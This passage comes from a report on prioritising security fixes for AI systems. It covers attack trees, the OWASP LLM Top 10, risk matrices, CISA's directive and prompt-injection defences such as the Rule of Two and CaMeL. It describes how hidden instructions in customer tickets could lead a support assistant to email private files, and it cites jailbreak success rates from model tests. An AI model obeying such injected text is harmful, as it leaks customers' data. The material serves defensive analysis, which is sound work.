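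Each route has preconditions, such as stealing a user's session, followed by the attack itself, such as prompt injection. Each step gets a CVSS exploitability sub-score, which measures ease of attack and has a maximum of 3.9. Steps without a CVE use the values from a similar flaw that has one. The easiest step counts when the attacker can choose among several, and the hardest counts when the attacker needs all of them. Damage is added only once, at the goal, so the same stolen session can lead to different scores depending on what the attacker does with it.

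The mail-order company could treat the leak of a customer's file as an attacker's goal. Anyone can file a ticket, and if the injection is just as easy, the route has an exploitability of 3.9. A serious loss of confidentiality adds 3.6, for a score of 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi model human review as a change from "no user needed" to "user needed", so if an employee approves each email, exploitability falls to 2.8 and the score to 6.5.

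Each control also has a cost score from 1 to 4, so a team can compare the difficulty it adds for attackers with its cost. A list of permitted tool calls typically scores 1 or 2, while encrypting and authenticating every connection between services scores 3. In the hospital system, many attacks passed through the same few points, so a control at one of them could block several routes. A list of separately scored flaws would not show these shared points.

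Their arithmetic can mislead, though. The difficulty of the final attack depends partly on whether most of its preconditions are hard, and a tie counts as hard. If there are two easy ways in and the team blocks only one, the resulting tie means the final attack's exploitability can fall from 2.8 to 1.6, even though the attacker can still use the other way in. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this treatment of ties conservative, but it can lead defenders to underestimate the risk.

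The scores are not probabilities. The method scores a sequence of steps by its hardest step, so two equally hard steps get the same score as one. But if each step independently succeeds half the time, the attacker completes both only a quarter of the time. Alerts and logs don't change exploitability in this method, although they can greatly reduce the loss. The trees are more reliable for deciding where to put controls than for ranking attack routes.

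*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) starts with a score closer to expected loss. It sorts more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities and scores each group by multiplying likelihood by impact, with a curve that gives extra weight to severe outcomes. It then adjusts the result for the setting, the legal category, technical exposure, conditions of use and the risk that remains after controls. It uses simulations to estimate how much the score could vary.

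This approach covers harms that CVSS leaves out, including failures with no attacker, such as a model that gets worse as its data changes. It also requires the assessor to make many more judgements. A simulation can show how uncertain inputs affect the score, but the mail-order company cannot learn from it, or from the 1,200 incidents, how often customers will file malicious tickets.

### Ranking by votes and incidents

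A team without time to score anything may start from a published list. In August, OWASP (2026) released the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for applications that use large language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, meaning that a system can do more than it needs to
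4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption of resources
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect document search
10. Improper output handling

This edition is the first to combine experts' votes with a large set of incidents. According to Cyber Security News, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and records of harm from AI, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. It reports that the project gave votes a weight of roughly 75% and incidents 25%. In its announcement, OWASP (2026) says the project tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents but does not give the weights.

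With weights like these, the votes usually determine the ranking. If both parts use the same ten-point scale and the project takes their weighted average, a category one point behind on votes must be more than three points ahead on incidents to overtake. Prompt injection could then come first with 10 for votes and 2 for incidents, a total of 8.0, while a category with 5 for votes and 9 for incidents would get 6.0.

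The rankings in the OWASP LLM Top 10 seem to have differed from the incident data. Prompt injection stayed first despite few recorded cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation was among the most common categories in the incident data but rose only from ninth to seventh. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the guide's comment that such disagreements "taught us more than the agreements did."

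There are reasons not to rely on incidents alone. A false answer from a chatbot is easy to notice and report, and it needs no attacker. An injected instruction may leave no trace except an email that looks like part of the assistant's normal work, so the true number of injections is probably higher than the recorded one. Vulnerability databases also list flaws that nobody has exploited, so some of the 7,714 entries may not be attacks. However, the voters work in AI security and have heard about prompt injection for years, so their votes may partly reflect how much people discuss it. The 75% is a judgement about how far to trust each source, and the list would be different at 50%.

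Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement, says the two kinds of evidence agree most clearly on excessive agency. ReversingLabs reports that this category rose from sixth place in 2025 to third. The mail-order company can act on that without knowing how often anyone attacks assistants like its own. It can check whether its assistant needs to email any address or only that of the customer who filed the ticket.

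## Rules that turn scores into deadlines

Organisations use rules to turn ratings into a priority or a date, because a score or a ranked list doesn't show how long a repair can wait. The most familiar of these rules is the risk matrix.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. An assessor rates each from 1 to 5, and many organisations multiply the two ratings to get a score out of 25. A typical scale, with invented values, might be:

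| Rating | Likelihood in a year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | $10,000 |
| 2 | 1% | $100,000 |
| 3 | 10% | $1 million |
| 4 | 50% | $10 million |
| 5 | 90% | $100 million |

Multiplying the ratings does not give an expected loss, because they are only ranks. A rare $100 million event with likelihood 2 and impact 5 scores 10, as does an event with likelihood 5 and impact 2, but their expected losses are $1 million and $90,000. The scores can also put events in the wrong order. An event with likelihood 5 and impact 3 scores 15, but its expected loss is $900,000, less than that of the $100 million event.

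Rare disasters score too low because each step up the impact scale multiplies the loss by ten, while going from 4 to 5 multiplies the score by only 1.25. If both scales rise tenfold at each step, adding the ratings works better than multiplying them, because each extra point then means ten times the expected loss. On a likelihood scale that runs from 0.01% to 100%, the two events that tied at 10 would score 3 + 5 = 8 and 5 + 2 = 7 (likelihood plus impact).

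Some matrices colour the cells instead of using arithmetic. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes fewer than 10%. It can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. According to Cox, when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe events tend to be rarer, a matrix can do worse than ranking at random.

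A small matrix shows how. Suppose it rates a flaw High if its likelihood is over 50% and its loss over $500,000, Medium if only one of these is true, and Low if neither is:

| Flaw | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| B | 5% | $700,000 | $35,000 | Medium |
| C | 70% | $50,000 | $35,000 | Medium |

Flaw A has four times the expected loss of either of the others but gets the lowest rating. Cox adds that a matrix can't show how to divide a budget, because its categories leave out what each countermeasure costs and how much risk it removes.

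Matrices have a reasonable defence. Flaw A is not far below either limit, and a matrix makes fewer serious mistakes when the risks differ widely and its colours follow lines of equal expected loss. A team that can't tell a 0.5% chance from a 1.5% chance also loses little by putting both in one band. Filling in a matrix makes people state their estimates where colleagues can dispute them, whereas many companies would otherwise rely on unrecorded opinions. Cox himself recommends using matrices cautiously rather than abolishing them. A matrix is adequate for separating obviously urgent flaws from obviously trivial ones, but security teams mostly disagree about the flaws in between, such as a severe one that attackers rarely use and a moderate one that they use often.

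To use OWASP's Risk Rating, an assessor scores eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9, four about the attackers and four about the flaw, and averages them. Impact is the average of four more factors, either technical or business. An average below 3 is Low, from 3 to below 6 is Medium, and 6 or more is High. OWASP introduces the method as likelihood times impact, but in the standard version the assessor looks up the two ratings in a three-by-three table instead of multiplying them.

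Plausible ratings for the mail-order company's malicious tickets give a likelihood of 6.75 and an impact of 4.0. The gateway bug, on a page that only office staff can load, might get 4.75 and 7.5. Both flaws are High in the table, so the company still doesn't know which to deal with first. Averaging has also narrowed the gap between the likelihoods. The chances in the earlier example were 40% and 0.5%, an eightyfold difference, but one likelihood score is only 1.4 times the other.

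### A decision tree instead of a score

SSVC, the decision tree in the earlier comparisons, came from Carnegie Mellon University and does without arithmetic. CISA's original version allows these answers to its four questions:

- *Exploitation*: none, public demonstration code, or an active attack
- *Automatable*: yes or no
- *Technical impact*: partial or total control
- *Mission and well-being*: low, medium or high harm to the organisation's work and to the public

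The four actions range in urgency from Track, which means fixing the flaw on the normal update schedule, to Act, which means fixing it as soon as possible with senior managers involved.

The SSVC tree gives an action rather than a score because its inputs are categories, and nobody knows how to weigh automation against control. Its designers instead decided what to do about each combination of inputs. A team that disagrees with a decision can find the branch and change it, which is harder with the CVSS formula. But the results are coarse, because SSVC is in effect a matrix with four dimensions, and Cox's point about poor resolution applies to it too.

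Suppose the mail-order company's gateway is open to the internet and has a newly announced bug that lets strangers run commands. Nobody has exploited the bug or published attack code, so exploitation is "none". An attack could be automated and would give total control, and the company judges the wider harm to be medium. The result is Track, so the gateway can wait for the next routine update. Public attack code would change the result only to Track\*, but an active attack would change it to Act.

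Attackers reached Langflow within 20 hours, so Track is bad advice for an exposed gateway. CISA's original tree doesn't include exposure, so the same gateway would get the same result behind a firewall. The version of SSVC for organisations that install software does include exposure.

### CISA's directive of June 2026

On 10 June 2026 CISA made exposure part of its own rule when it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets repair deadlines for US federal civilian agencies. The directive doesn't bind private companies or national security systems. CISA (2026) presents it as a merger of two older directives, one on internet-facing systems and one on the KEV catalogue. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes the old deadline for KEV flaws as 14 days for recent CVEs and six months for those from before 2021. CISA sometimes allowed only one or three days, for reasons that runZero,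 a security company whose head of research used to run a vulnerability section at CISA, calls "a little mysterious".

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaces these with four yes-or-no questions:

- *Exposure*: can untrusted people reach the vulnerable machine over a public network?
- *KEV status*: is the CVE in the KEV catalogue?
- *Automation*: can an attacker automate every step, from finding targets to exploiting them?
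- *Technical impact*: does the attacker gain total control of the machine, rather than partial control?

CISA undertakes to publish answers to the last three for every CVE. Each agency has to work out exposure for itself.

Verma and Hindman (2026), in *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE*, point out two changes from the older tree. Demonstration code no longer has its own answer, though it can help an analyst judge whether an attack is automatable. CISA also dropped the question about mission and well-being, which makes the answers easier to check. But two exposed machines with the same flaw now get the same deadline, even if one holds customers' records and the other is an empty test server.

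The four answers give 16 combinations. CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, publishes them in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*:

| In KEV? | Exposed? | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
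| No | Yes | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + triage |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days + triage | 3 days | 3 days + triage |

"Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. "Triage" is a forensic check for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

The 16 cells are simpler to read as a count of yeses, with total control counted as a yes. Any flaw with at least three yeses has a deadline of three days. Two yeses usually mean 14 days, but the deadline is 60 days if the two are automation and total control. A KEV entry alone means 14 days, and exposure or automation alone means 60.

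Giving an attacker total control doesn't by itself change a flaw's deadline. On a machine that strangers can't reach, total control affects the deadline only if the flaw is both in the KEV catalogue and automatable. In a ranking by severity, a flaw that gives total control starts near the top of the list.

Some summaries of the directive get the three-day cases wrong. The table allows 14 days for a KEV flaw that gives total control if the machine isn't exposed and the attack can't be automated, but Tenable lists every KEV flaw that gives total control as a three-day case. Tenable also reserves deferral for flaws that meet none of the four criteria, although a flaw that meets only the total-control criterion can be deferred too. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* describes the three-day cases correctly.

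### When a deadline moves

A deadline changes when the answers do. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that taking a machine off the internet can change it. How much time this gains depends on the other answers:

| Flaw | What changes | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, automatable, total control | Agency takes the machine off the internet | 3 days | 60 days |
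| In KEV, not automatable, total control | Agency takes the machine off the internet | 3 days + triage | 14 days |
| In KEV, automatable, total control | Agency takes the machine off the internet | 3 days + triage | 3 days + triage |
| Internal, automatable, total control | CISA adds the flaw to KEV | 60 days | 3 days + triage |
| Internal, not automatable | CISA adds the flaw to KEV | Next upgrade | 14 days |

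Closing off the machine does not extend the deadline in the third row. This is sensible because someone may have broken in while it was open, and an intruder who gets into the network another way could still use the flaw. Closing it off at once is still worth doing. Zafran's *CISA's BOD 26-04 Signals the End of Patch Everything* notes that few teams can test and install a patch on all their machines in 72 hours, while a firewall change can take minutes.

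The second row is less reassuring because the machine may have been compromised while it was exposed to the internet. The table no longer requires triage once the machine is offline, but a careful team would check it anyway.

The fourth row needs the most preparation. An agency may have scheduled a repair for next month and then learn it has only three days. These are calendar days, as IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) points out, so a flaw listed on a Friday is due on Monday.

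### Checking for an intruder

Patching a machine closes the way in but doesn't usually remove an attacker who is already inside. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* gives this as CISA's reason for requiring triage. Inside Privacy summarises CISA's suggested timetable, which starts when the flaw enters the KEV catalogue:

| Hours after listing | Work |
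|---|---|
| 0–2 | Decide whether triage applies, call in the response team, and set up communications that don't depend on the suspect machines |
| 2–24 | Save evidence, starting with the contents of memory, then install the patch |
| 6–24 | Isolate the affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the attacker too soon |
| 24–48 | Look for unauthorised access, movement to other machines, hidden ways back in, and stolen data |
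| 48–72 | Write a report and decide whether to escalate |

The order matters because restarting a machine to finish a patch can erase the traces in its memory. On an AI gateway, the team would also need to replace the access keys.

CISA had a chance to use the new rule almost immediately, because Ivanti had disclosed a flaw in Sentry, a gateway product, on 9 June, the day before the directive. The flaw let a stranger run commands with full privileges. Verma and Hindman report that CISA listed it on Thursday 11 June with a deadline of Sunday 14 June, and told agencies to take each machine's exposure into account. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable machines, soon found 19 exposed copies. Zafran reports that two already had back doors, which a patch alone would not have removed.

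### Start date, workload and cloud services

Agencies have to meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive, but CISA is already setting short deadlines. By the day of the directive, runZero had counted 31 KEV entries with three-day deadlines. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that CISA had set another deadline of a few days at most, while it was still unclear how widespread successful attacks were.

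CISA has responded to worries about the workload by saying that very little of it is urgent. When it tried the rule on data from one large agency, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. About 60% could wait for the next upgrade, though Tenable gives a slightly higher figure. Tenable also explains that CISA counted instances, so one flaw on 50 machines counts 50 times. In these proportions, an agency with 10,000 instances would have to fix 100 in three days and about 3,900 in 14 or 60 days, and could leave about 6,000 until the next upgrade.

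A rule based on CVSS scores of 7.0 or more would have selected over half of the Microsoft flaws in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, so 1% is a large reduction. But the trial measured only how much work its rule creates. Nobody has reported how many of the deferred flaws attackers went on to exploit, so the rule's coverage is unknown. The proportions would also differ at an organisation with most of its machines reachable from the internet.

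Companies that sell cloud services to the government face a stricter version. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies these services, had planned to make its new vulnerability rules compulsory in June 2027. After the directive, FedRAMP (2026) brought the date forward to 7 December 2026. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, but will lose it after that if they still don't comply.

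FedRAMP also requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless evidence shows otherwise. In the directive's table, this assumption would leave only the last two columns. No flaw could wait for the next upgrade, and an exposed flaw outside the KEV catalogue would have a deadline of 3 or 14 days instead of 14 or 60. In return, providers have more choice about how to respond. They can mitigate a flaw until attackers can no longer automate its exploitation or reach it over the internet, after which it may not need a full repair.

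### Objections to the directive

KEV entries come late, which delays the answer to the KEV question. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), complains that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers are using but CISA hasn't yet listed. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, writes that evidence of exploitation is often available days, months or years before CISA lists a flaw. His employer, VulnCheck, sells that evidence, but the independent studies also found the catalogue late and incomplete.

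The table partly answers this objection, because an exposed, automatable flaw that gives total control has a three-day deadline even without a KEV entry. Langflow would have qualified on the day of its advisory. But three days is too slow against attackers who arrive in 20 hours, and the table doesn't require triage until CISA lists the flaw. An agency could meet its deadline by patching on the third day and not check until weeks later for an intruder who got in on the first. The directive sets maximum times, so an agency with its own evidence of attacks can act sooner.

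Data for the other questions is also incomplete. Garrity found that CISA had published SSVC answers for 45.8% of CVEs, although every CVE is supposed to have them under the directive. CISA began publishing the answers in 2024, so many of the CVEs without them are probably older. An analyst can infer some missing answers from the CVSS vector. A flaw is probably automatable if attackers can exploit it over a network without a login or a user's help, and high ratings for both confidentiality and integrity suggest total control. When the answer about automation is missing, FedRAMP's assumption is safer than treating the blank as a no.

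Attackers also exploit flaws by hand. Garrity shows a record in which both CISA and VulnCheck rate a flaw as actively exploited, not automatable and giving total control. The table still sets a three-day repair deadline if the machine is exposed, but it allows 14 days if the machine is internal, even though a patient attacker with a particular target may not need automation. CISA accepts this gap deliberately. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) quotes the agency's explanation that intruders inside a network mostly rely on valid passwords and weak configurations, which patches don't fix. CISA recommends dividing the network into separate zones and using login methods that resist phishing.

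That argument is a sound reason to spend less time on internal patches, provided the agency spends the time it saves on these other defences. Kevin Greene of the security firm BeyondTrust, quoted by SecurityWeek, objects that the directive concentrates on CVEs and leaves out excessive access rights, which determine how far an intruder can get.

Chained flaws are another weak point, because the table treats each CVE separately. Verma and Hindman give the example of an exposed web server with a flaw that scores 9.8 and an internal Windows flaw that scores 7.2. They claim that both would get relaxed deadlines because neither is in the KEV catalogue. The web server probably wouldn't, since an exposed flaw that gives total control has to be fixed within 14 days, or three if it is automatable. Their example works better for the Windows flaw, which could wait at least 60 days even though it would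 let an intruder take over the rest of the network. They also note that analysts should, under SSVC's own guidance, judge automation for the whole chain, as a team would have to do with LiteLLM and Starlette.

The deadlines may be too short. CISA's officials cite Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. According to CyberScoop, the median time to fix one completely rose to 43 days. Most of the flaws weren't fully fixed, so that median presumably leaves them out and understates the typical delay. Meeting a three-day deadline would mean fixing flaws at least 14 times as fast. In an alert, Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns companies against adopting them as a general standard.

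CISA replies that it consulted several agencies beforehand and that deferring low-risk repairs will free people for the urgent ones. The 43-day figure comes from organisations that had to treat far more flaws as urgent, so it doesn't show that an agency can't fix 1% of them in three days. But freeing people doesn't help much when the delay comes from testing a patch or finding forgotten servers, and it doesn't help when no patch exists. CISA treats installing the patch as the default and asks agencies with severe difficulties to contact it. According to SecurityWeek, its older directive had no penalty for missing a deadline. Compliance from December onwards will be better evidence than either side has now.

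Even agencies that keep up will need a way to order flaws that share a deadline. If 40 flaws are due in three days, the table doesn't show which to fix first. Thorsten Rosendahl of Cisco Talos, cited by Help Net Security, recommends also considering EPSS. A team could use it to set that order.

### Using the rule for an AI system

The directive works well for the ordinary software around a model, such as gateways and workflow tools. These have CVEs, and a team can usually answer all four questions on the day an advisory comes out. The directive doesn't set a deadline for a weakness that has no CVE, such as an assistant's tendency to follow instructions in a ticket.

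The mail-order company can still ask the questions itself. Strangers can file tickets over the internet, a script could send thousands of them, and the assistant gives an attacker partial control. With no known attacks, the deadline in the table is 14 days. The company can't use the KEV catalogue to check for exploitation here, so it would have to use its own logs and reports from similar businesses. If it found an injected instruction in a real ticket, the deadline would fall to three days. No patch exists, so the deadline would have to apply to a mitigation, such as allowing the assistant to email only the customer who filed the ticket.

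Exposure is harder to judge for an agent that reads email because outsiders can reach the model by email even when its server is behind a firewall, as with EchoLeak. CERT/CC defines an exposed asset as one that untrusted people can access over public networks, wherever it is located, and an analyst could fairly count the agent as exposed under that definition. But the directive requires agencies to tag machines that outsiders can reach at a routable internet address, and Tenable defines exposure in those terms. An inventory built this way would mark the agent as unexposed, so an automatable flaw that gives partial control would have a deadline of 60 days instead of 14. An assessment of an agent's exposure therefore has to include everyone who can write something the agent will read.

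Success rates cause a similar problem. CERT/CC counts technical impact as partial if an exploit offers only a small random chance of total control, which seems to cover an injection that works once in 100 attempts. But when attempts are easy to make and nobody is watching for failures, the team should rate the whole series of attempts as giving total control.

The table is least suitable for severe attacks that are rare. Suppose a company keeps a valuable model's weights on an internal storage server with a flaw that gives attackers total control. If attackers can't automate the attack and CISA hasn't listed the flaw, the repair can wait until the next major upgrade, which may be years away. The deadline would be the same if the server held nothing valuable. In the earlier invented example, the expected loss from theft of the weights was $250,000 a year (0.5% of $50 million). A company with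 that much at stake needs to set its own, shorter deadline for the server.

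## Protecting against likely attacks of moderate severity

The mail-order company has no patch for its support assistant, and anyone can send the assistant a malicious ticket at any time. Attackers can just as easily repeat attempts to steal access keys for commercial models or scan the internet for AI tools that their owners left open. Each success usually costs the victim a limited amount, but attackers can keep trying all year.

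### How often attackers try

The best evidence of real attacks concerns exposed tools and stolen credentials. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting a critical flaw in MLflow, a program for managing machine-learning projects, to steal credentials and other secrets. The attackers who reached Langflow within 20 hours were also after keys. Such attackers scan the whole internet, so being little known doesn't make a small company safe. These cases don't show how many keys attackers steal in a year, and a victim may notice nothing except an unusually large bill.

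Stephens, in *Vulnerability Prioritization Is Broken*, cites a 540% rise in reports of prompt injection over one year and a 233% rise in findings of excessive agency. Both figures come from the 2025 report of HackerOne, whose platform lets companies pay outside researchers for finding flaws. They count weaknesses that researchers found, and would rise if more companies launched assistants or started paying for such reports, even if no attacker did anything. Recorded attacks are scarce, as OWASP's incident data showed. A company's own tickets are better evidence of how often anyone attacks its assistant.

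### Why a lower success rate is not enough

Suppose the company receives 1,000 malicious tickets a year and its filter lets 1% of them succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

- 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.996%

A filter ten times as good would still leave a 63% chance that at least one attack succeeds. To bring that chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to fall to about one in 20,000.

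The better filter is still worth having. When several attacks can succeed in a year, the expected loss is the number of attempts times the success rate times the loss per success. If each success costs $2,400, ten cost $24,000, the same expected loss as in the earlier malicious-ticket example. The better filter would reduce that to $2,400. But if a single success lets an attacker copy the whole customer database, the chance of at least one success matters most, and the filter barely helps. The company therefore also has to limit the loss from a single success.

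Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6, when the model worked through a computer's graphical interface, succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts and had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th. Independent attempts would have reached that level after about eight. Some tasks are probably easy to attack, while others resist almost everything. Attempts can also resemble each other, and repeating an attack that doesn't work adds little danger. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of test attacks may contain the same attack many times.

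Attackers who learn from failed attempts succeed more often than repetition alone would suggest. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker kept adapting, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Moving from single messages to conversations raised the success rate about ninefold against GPT-5.4, to nearly 25%, and from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks on Amazon's three models succeeded less often in the long conversations than with single messages, so a single-message test can underestimate or overestimate a model's vulnerability.

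### Success rates in developers' 2026 tests

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, gives separate results for three kinds of work. These are the figures with the model's extended reasoning switched on:

| Work | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Attempts that succeeded with safeguards | Scenarios with a success with safeguards |
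|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the computer tests without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts worked, an average of 0.54%. All the successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, so the success rate there was about 7.5%. A company can't tell from the average whether its own assistant resembles that scenario or the 13 in which no attempt worked.

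The zeros in the last row depend on auto mode, which checks incoming text and has a second check that blocks dangerous actions. The title of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic for a result from 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios are typical of real use, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, by the rule of three used earlier for tickets.

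Newer or more capable models aren't always harder to attack. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Anthropic's Mythos 5 but 0.93% of the time against its Sonnet 5. A company that switches models could therefore lose most of its protection against these attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, on a set of attacks from the testing company Gray Swan. Anthropic reports 2.0% for Opus 5, also within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan set. The two sets differ, and OpenAI's may be harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, scored 27.0% on OpenAI's set and 20.0% on Anthropic's. Another difference is that OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without any.

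Failure rates also depend on the type of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate as about 0.05% when the user is the attacker and 3.77% when the instructions are hidden in material the model retrieves. It cautions that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. Anthropic's adaptive tests, for instance, let attackers practise on the exact scenarios, while a stranger filing tickets doesn't know how the company has set up its assistant but may have much more time to try.

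### Why prompt injection may be permanent

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025) that prompt injection may never go away completely. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the website's database. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

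A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the company's instructions and the customer's ticket as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the ticket as data, train the model to give priority to the company's instructions, or try to detect attacks, but these measures only make mistakes less likely. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it has powers an attacker lacks and can always be tricked into misusing them. Lists of forbidden phrases are especially weak because attackers can reword their instructions.

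The test results since then show that developers can make successful attacks rare. This doesn't refute him, because he denies only that they can guarantee no attack will ever succeed. He therefore recommends restricting the system's actions with ordinary software that gives the same answer every time, and not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable. That may be too strict for a company whose only alternative is tired employees, who also fall for tricks. The comparison depends on how many attacks the system will face and how much harm one successful attack would do.

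### What each measure changes

The table uses invented figures to show how the company might reduce the loss from malicious tickets. Each row keeps the measures above it:

| Measure added | Malicious tickets a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1% | $2,400 | $24,000 |
| Only customers with an order can file tickets | 500 | 1% | $2,400 | $12,000 |
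| The assistant can open only the current customer's file | 500 | 1% | $600 | $3,000 |
| The model that reads old tickets can't send email | 500 | 0.1% | $600 | $300 |
| An employee approves emails with attachments | 500 | 0.05% | $600 | $150 |
| Each customer can file only a few tickets a day | 200 | 0.05% | $600 | $60 |
| Alerts lead staff to stop attacks early | 200 | 0.05% | $300 | $30 |

How much a measure saves depends on which defences are already in place. Employee approval saves only $150 here because it is the fourth defence. If the company had introduced it alone, it would have saved $12,000, half of the original $24,000. If 5,000 emails a year have attachments and each takes 30 seconds to check, approval takes about 42 hours of work a year, which is well worth it for the only defence but not for the fourth.

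Removing exposure reduces the number of attempted attacks, and it works best for gateways and workflow tools. The company can't close its assistant to customers, but it can keep old tickets out of the document store unless an employee has approved them, so that less text written by strangers reaches the model.

Cutting the assistant's permissions reduces the loss from each successful attack, but requiring a login doesn't restrict its actions precisely enough. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it is authorised to do there. The assistant's account should therefore allow specific actions, such as reading one order, and refuse the rest even when the model requests them.

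### Separating untrusted text from the power to act

David C mentions a rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a customer's ticket could then do only what the customer could do on the website. If the ticket contained a hidden instruction to fetch someone else's file, the request would fail.

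Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a more general design rule. It allows an agent no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent takes in the attacker's instructions, can reach private data and can send it out. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft. An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or another reliable check.

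The mail-order assistant has all three, and each way of bringing it within the rule costs something:

| Property removed | New arrangement | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only employees can write to the assistant, and it reads only approved documents | Direct use by customers |
| B | It answers from public manuals and can't open customers' files | Answers about particular orders |
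| C | It drafts replies, and an employee checks and sends them | Immediate replies |

An agent's properties can also change during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that searches the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The text it collected may still contain an attacker's instructions, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

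Meta says the rule reliably reduces the severity of attacks but doesn't report how many attacks it prevented or how many tasks agents could no longer do. The rule also makes no distinction by amount, so an agent that can refund $50 and one that can refund $50,000 both have property C. Meta acknowledges that an agent within the rule can still give false answers or make mistakes, and that a person may approve a harmful action without checking it.

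CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google and ETH Zurich, keeps all three properties but separates the planning from the reading. David C cites it as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. If a customer asks when an order will arrive, it would work like this:

1. A model that sees only the customer's question writes a short program: look up the order, find the delivery date, and email the date to the customer.
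2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the order notes and extracts the date.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from and who may see it. Before sending the email, it checks the recipient and contents against the company's rules.

A hidden instruction in the order notes could make the second model return the wrong date, but it could not add a step that emails a customer's file to a stranger. If the instruction supplied a false email address, the software would identify the address as coming from untrusted text and could block the message. The protection doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack.

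This approach has drawbacks. Someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and the additional model calls take time and money. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, the protected agent completed fewer tasks than an unprotected one. Requests such as "do whatever this email asks" are hard to handle, because the program can't be complete until a model has read the email. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, but the user of a support assistant may be the attacker. The company would still have to limit each customer's request to what that customer is authorised to do.

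### Approval for actions that can't be undone

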